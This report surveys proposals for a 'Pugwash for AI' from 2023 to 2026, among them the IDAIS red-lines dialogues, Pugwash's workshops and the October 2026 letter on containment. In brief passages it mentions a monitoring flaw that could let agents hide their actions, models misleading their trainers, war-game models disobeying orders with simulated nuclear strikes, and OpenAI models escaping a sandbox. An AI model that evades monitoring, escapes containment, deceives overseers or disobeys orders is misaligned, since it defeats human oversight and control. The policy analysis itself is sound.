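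METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had examined OpenAI's internal defences earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its product safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

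## Proposals for a Pugwash for AI, 2023 to 2026

METR and Redwood Research could look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences only because OpenAI gave them access. Since 2023, scientists and former officials have proposed or founded several bodies that would not need a company's invitation. Some cite Pugwash as a precedent. They copy different parts of it, and a few take little more than the name.

### The call for a new Pugwash movement

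In the summer of 2023, 66 years after the first Pugwash conference in Nova Scotia, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a "new Pugwash Movement" on AI. Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, runs the think tank New America, and Chehadé used to run ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, they asked scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI.

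Governments and international bodies had already published scores of principles, so the movement would mostly connect the people involved and press for common measures. Most of Slaughter and Chehadé's essay describes the institutions this might require. One would gather evidence of harm, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Another would need the power to make and carry out decisions, like "a functioning UN Security Council". They preferred a loose network for harmonising regulation, modelled on the bodies that run the internet.

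As an example of such a network handling politics, the essay describes Ukraine's failed attempt in 2022 to get ICANN to remove Russia's .ru from the internet's master directory. But ICANN helps run that directory, which everyone online depends on. A network of AI experts would control nothing that developers need, and the essay does not explain how the network would get them to comply.

The essay also leaves out private talks between scientists from rival states, which were Pugwash's main method. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) again argued that scientists should set the limits for AI. Neither article seems to have led to a new organisation.

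### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the nearest equivalent to Pugwash's private meetings, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened them: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues, each of which produced a signed statement.

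| Meeting | Main subject | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Joint research, and red lines that would trigger a shutdown |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Five limits on AI systems, with registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and independent verification |
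| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Compulsory safety tests and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tests and delayed release above set levels of ability |

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the dialogues, usually with a local partner. Participants talk in private for a few days and then publish what they agree on under their own names. In Beijing and Shanghai they also presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them or mention any promise. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to Pugwash. The format is similar, but the comparison is not independent, because Noema's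 publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

Some participants have ties to companies or states. The Beijing signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include the chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer; the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. One researcher from the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, where an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI also signed. Nobody on the lists for the first four meetings gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer. The dialogues therefore had better access to Chinese developers than to the American companies building most of the leading models.

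Participants at the London meeting chose a subject on which the United States and China have similar interests. In their statement, they ask states, and those two in particular, to stop terrorists, criminals and lone individuals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They predict that within a year, people with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. They propose that governments and developers agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and developers cannot recall them afterward.

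Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese, with different figures for what is at stake. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The requests are the same in both.

### What became of the Beijing red lines

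Companies and governments have had more than two years to act on the Beijing statement, so it is the best test of whether the dialogues change anything. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
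- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

They wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to world markets depend on meeting a common standard, verified by an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

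Two months later, at a government summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union warned of AI that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, deceive its overseers or copy itself "without explicit human approval or permission". This is very close to the Beijing wording, although China did not sign. At the same summit, 16 companies, including Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model that they could not keep below them. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, urged the summit to seek consensus on red lines.

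But most of these ideas were older than the Beijing meeting. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 covered biological weapons, and OpenAI's first safety framework, published that December, covered cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, outside testers had checked whether it could copy itself. The Ditchley statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reprints, had also proposed red lines. In October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control, in an initiative that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites alongside later speeches by Chinese leaders.

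The Seoul ministers could have drawn on any of these. Some of the same people were involved at each stage. Bengio, for instance, had signed in Beijing and chaired the scientific report that governments received before the Seoul summit. The scientists' ideas therefore probably reached the ministers, but it is very hard to attribute this to any one meeting.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 did not cover deception, and the company added it in February 2025. By then experiments had shown models misleading their trainers, which was reason enough to add it, so the change does not show outside influence.

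The evidence of influence is clearer in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers, with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Tse signed the one in Shanghai that same month. The shared term "red lines" and the overlap in people suggest that the dialogues had some influence, although developers don't have to follow the framework.

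Even where companies adopted the same list of dangers, they changed what a red line meant. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to have certain abilities, while companies mostly treat those abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards. When OpenAI suspected that Astra might have roughly the ability that the Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids, it delayed the model, strengthened its controls and then released it. No country has tied access to its market to an international audit, and no leading developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety.

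In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that many of the Beijing signatories joined them, as did senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not those companies' chief executives. The appeal did not define the red lines, and Transformer expected little to come of it because of American opposition. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN agency ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, so they did reach international officials, but a citation does not commit anyone to act on them.

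The London statement does not use the term "red lines". Its thresholds for testing and delay are closer to what the leading companies already say they do, but it calls for fixing them in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

### Pugwash's own meetings on AI

Pugwash has approached AI mainly through nuclear weapons. On 13 July 2026 it held a one-day consultation in Rome with 20 specialists, some from industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if software selects what that person sees and leaves little time to think. A commander could then formally approve a recommendation with no real chance to question it.

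The participants discussed measures such as stronger authentication of orders, limits on silent software updates and promises not to attack nuclear command systems. They thought governments could agree that AI must never take the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody could yet verify compliance. The American and Chinese presidents had already endorsed human control over that decision in November 2024.

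The workshop's summary advises governments to regulate weapons and other dangerous applications instead of all AI development. This is almost the opposite of the Beijing approach, which would limit what developers may build. Governments would find the narrower task easier, and it suits Pugwash's expertise. But rules for military use would do little about a commercial model that escapes from its developer's test computers, as OpenAI's models did that same month.

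The summary, which is not a consensus statement, mentions several possible institutions, including an AI security summit, a standard-setting organisation and a global industry association for AI safety. It also identifies a more modest job that Pugwash could do itself, which is to bring together experts from AI companies and governments. Each side needs the other's experts because AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons, and governments do not understand well enough how companies build and deploy commercial systems.

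A much more public event followed from 14 to 16 July at the pope's estate in Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. Pugwash helped to organise it, and its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes a gathering of laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, industry representatives and AI workers worried about the technology. The participants wanted to build public pressure as well as discuss policy, and on the last day they launched the Rome Declaration, which contains six principles.

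The declaration repeats an objection that Japanese physicists raised in Pugwash in the 1960s, that fear and the threat of mutual destruction cannot provide lasting security. It is a moral appeal in the tradition of Russell's manifesto, and nobody has yet shown that it changed any government's or company's plans.

### Making arms control a research subject

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) more or less take deterrence for granted. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, but wrote in a personal capacity. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and they addressed it to the AI researchers who attend.

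Their argument starts from verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned, so they measured the neutrons that the warheads gave off. No similar instrument exists for AI, and an inspector with full access to a military model still could not establish whether it would start a war.

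Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated the conflict to some extent, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Developers have since replaced these models several times, and a game differs from real military command, but military buyers have no reliable test for the replacements either.

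Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to invent the missing tools. One idea is to monitor how much computing power countries use for military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. They suggest that computing power may predict danger better in military systems than in civilian ones, but present this as a hypothesis to test. A more basic difficulty is that an army could use a model that a company had trained in an ordinary data centre. They report that defence contractors are forming partnerships with AI companies, so monitoring only military computers could miss the most capable systems.

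They also acknowledge that arms control can expose a country's vulnerabilities, and that some scholars think it can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power. Governments never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention because so many public and private laboratories did dual-use work, and software would probably be harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", and recommend starting with measures that make military programmes more transparent. They reply to the sceptics that political obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is a reason to try but does not make success more likely.

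The paper mentions Pugwash in one sentence, as a famous example of scientists helping to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. It asks for places where AI researchers can talk openly with diplomats and military experts, but does not propose a particular organisation. It also asks researchers to work on verification, which they can start without waiting for a treaty.

### The letter of October 2026

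On 13 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other scientists published a letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries and quotes three requests:

1. Organisations that develop, test or deploy such models should keep them in highly secure containment, and at first disconnect them from outside networks by default.
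2. An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving models access to the internet.
3. Developers should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

Disconnecting a test computer is a clear request, and outsiders could in principle check it. A physical gap would also have been much harder to cross than the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped in July. But companies sell these models as assistants that work online, so a strict reading, which would also disconnect finished products, would keep the most capable models off the market until the new body had approved another method.

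The registry could spread lessons that companies now share only when they choose to. But developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice theirs, so the body would also need reports from victims.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their letter, which attributes some of the incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun and the signatories therefore disagree less about what went wrong than about what to do next. If careless engineering is the whole problem, ordinary security rules may be enough.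 The signatories expect the same carelessness to do far more damage as models improve.

Governments showed little sign of wanting a new body. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. In September six large companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures that nobody can enforce. But some executives had already accepted part of the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an international standards body, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, according to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). It is unclear whether they would also support compulsory reporting of failures.

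The proposals differ most in who would take part and how much they would keep private.

| Proposal or body | Who takes part | Ties to companies and states | Privacy | Main request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and Chehadé | Scientists, ethicists and humanitarians worldwide | Would work with both | Not specified | A framework and new institutions | Governments, companies and civic groups |
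| IDAIS | Invited Chinese and Western experts | Some participants work for developers or state bodies | Private talks, signed public statements | Red lines, later thresholds | Mostly governments, also developers |
| Pugwash workshop | 20 invited specialists | Includes people from industry | Private talks, public summary | Rules for military uses | Governments |
| Nobel laureates' assembly | Laureates, experts, clergy and AI workers | Industry attended, and the Vatican provided the site | Panels and a public declaration | Six principles on AI and nuclear weapons | The public and governments |
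| Fujimoto and Benz | AI researchers, diplomats and military experts | Authors work for a US government laboratory | Open discussion | Research on verification | AI researchers |
| October letter | 463 signatories | New body would consult governments | Incident reports eventually public | Containment, standards and reporting | Developers and governments |

### Panels that only assess the evidence

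Other international groups of scientists look similar but have a different job. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, commissioned a regular review of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but the writers had full control of the content. The writers summarise what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks, and leave policy to governments.

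The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar limit. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. They serve in a personal capacity and produce assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. In July, governments discussed AI at a UN meeting in Geneva that drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Very few of the participants could have spoken frankly in private about their own country's most sensitive systems.

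Singapore uses its meetings to influence what scientists study. In May 2026 its government hosted researchers from several countries and institutions, including the Chinese company Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) aims to increase investment in safety research so that it keeps up with AI's abilities. Like Rogaway in his lecture to cryptographers, Singapore encourages useful work without asking anyone to stop other work.

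These panels can still make restraint easier, because rivals are more likely to agree on a limit if they already accept the same account of the danger, which a panel with members from many countries can provide. But assessments don't include guidance on whether a developer should release its next model. Bengio chairs the safety report and also signs appeals for restraint, which gives critics a reason to question the report's neutrality. The report has many contributors, which somewhat limits the influence of any one person's views.

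### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists several common objections to the analogy. Private ownership is probably the most damaging of these to the idea of a Pugwash for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash discussed, so a scientist who persuaded an official had reached someone with authority over them. A government that accepts advice about AI must then regulate companies to act on it, and in 2026 the US government mostly preferred to ask for their voluntary cooperation.

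Many leading AI scientists also work for those companies. Pugwash's participants had contacts in their governments to report to, and a researcher at Anthropic or Zhipu could likewise report to the company's managers. But company researchers often own shares in their employers and cannot freely tell a competitor how their newest model works. Professors can speak more openly but may not know these details. A dialogue needs both groups, but the first four IDAIS meetings had very few staff from American developers.

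AI's commercial value makes restraint more expensive than it was for governments, which saved money when they cancelled missiles. A company that shelves a model loses customers to its rivals, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year. By contrast, biologists could give up mirror bacteria fairly easily because almost nobody needed them.

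AI also develops faster than diplomacy. Americans brought the case against missile defence to Pugwash in 1964, and the American and Soviet governments signed the ABM Treaty eight years later. Eight years before the October 2026 letter, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2. A definition of a dangerous model could easily be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it. Rules about behaviour, such as reporting every escape, might work better.

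The superpowers also agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster. Hatz describes an argument that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable to attack and saw an advantage in limiting the weapons' spread. The leading AI powers have no comparable agreement about what would make their rivalry stable, and leading AI scientists disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

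### Where it still holds

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can show what will not work. In 1946 the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international agency. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan seemed to preserve the American lead. Beijing would probably respond in much the same way to a proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead.

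The small number of developers is a more direct similarity. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford to train the most capable models. Szilard's plan of 1939 needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, and it failed because one of them refused. AI has a comparable problem with open-weight models, since a single release can put a dangerous ability beyond everyone's control. Still, gathering the heads of ten companies is easier than gathering every researcher in computer science. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and nearly agreed on another round in 2026, so even direct competitors can cooperate on safety.

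The rivalry between the United States and China is the strongest argument for private meetings. Each government has reason to fear falling behind if it slows down alone, and neither can easily judge what the other's laboratories are doing. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit these talks with helping to prepare the first official meeting on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy is affiliated with Brookings, and the governments had their own reasons to meet, so the claim has the same weakness as many claims by Pugwash's members.

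At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold new official talks on AI safety, which began in September. Unofficial contacts are still useful, because official negotiators cannot easily try out an idea that their superiors have not approved. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China which found that trust mattered most for complex technologies, since explaining a safeguard can expose secrets. An engineer who has met her counterpart several times can better judge how much she can safely explain and whether to believe what she hears about an accident.

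Politics has made scientific contact through conferences and government agencies less reliable. In 2026 NeurIPS barred certain Chinese researchers from submitting or reviewing papers because of American sanctions, and Chinese scientific organisations turned away from the conference, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Sixteen Chinese societies then founded their own AI governance group, which opposes "exclusive 'small circles'" in science. The US government also stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only two days before the October letter.

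Politics would affect a private channel too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value safety talks partly for what they might reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a reason to keep talking, but also gives Beijing a reason to choose its participants carefully and tell them what to say, as the Communist Party did when it sent scientists to Pugwash.
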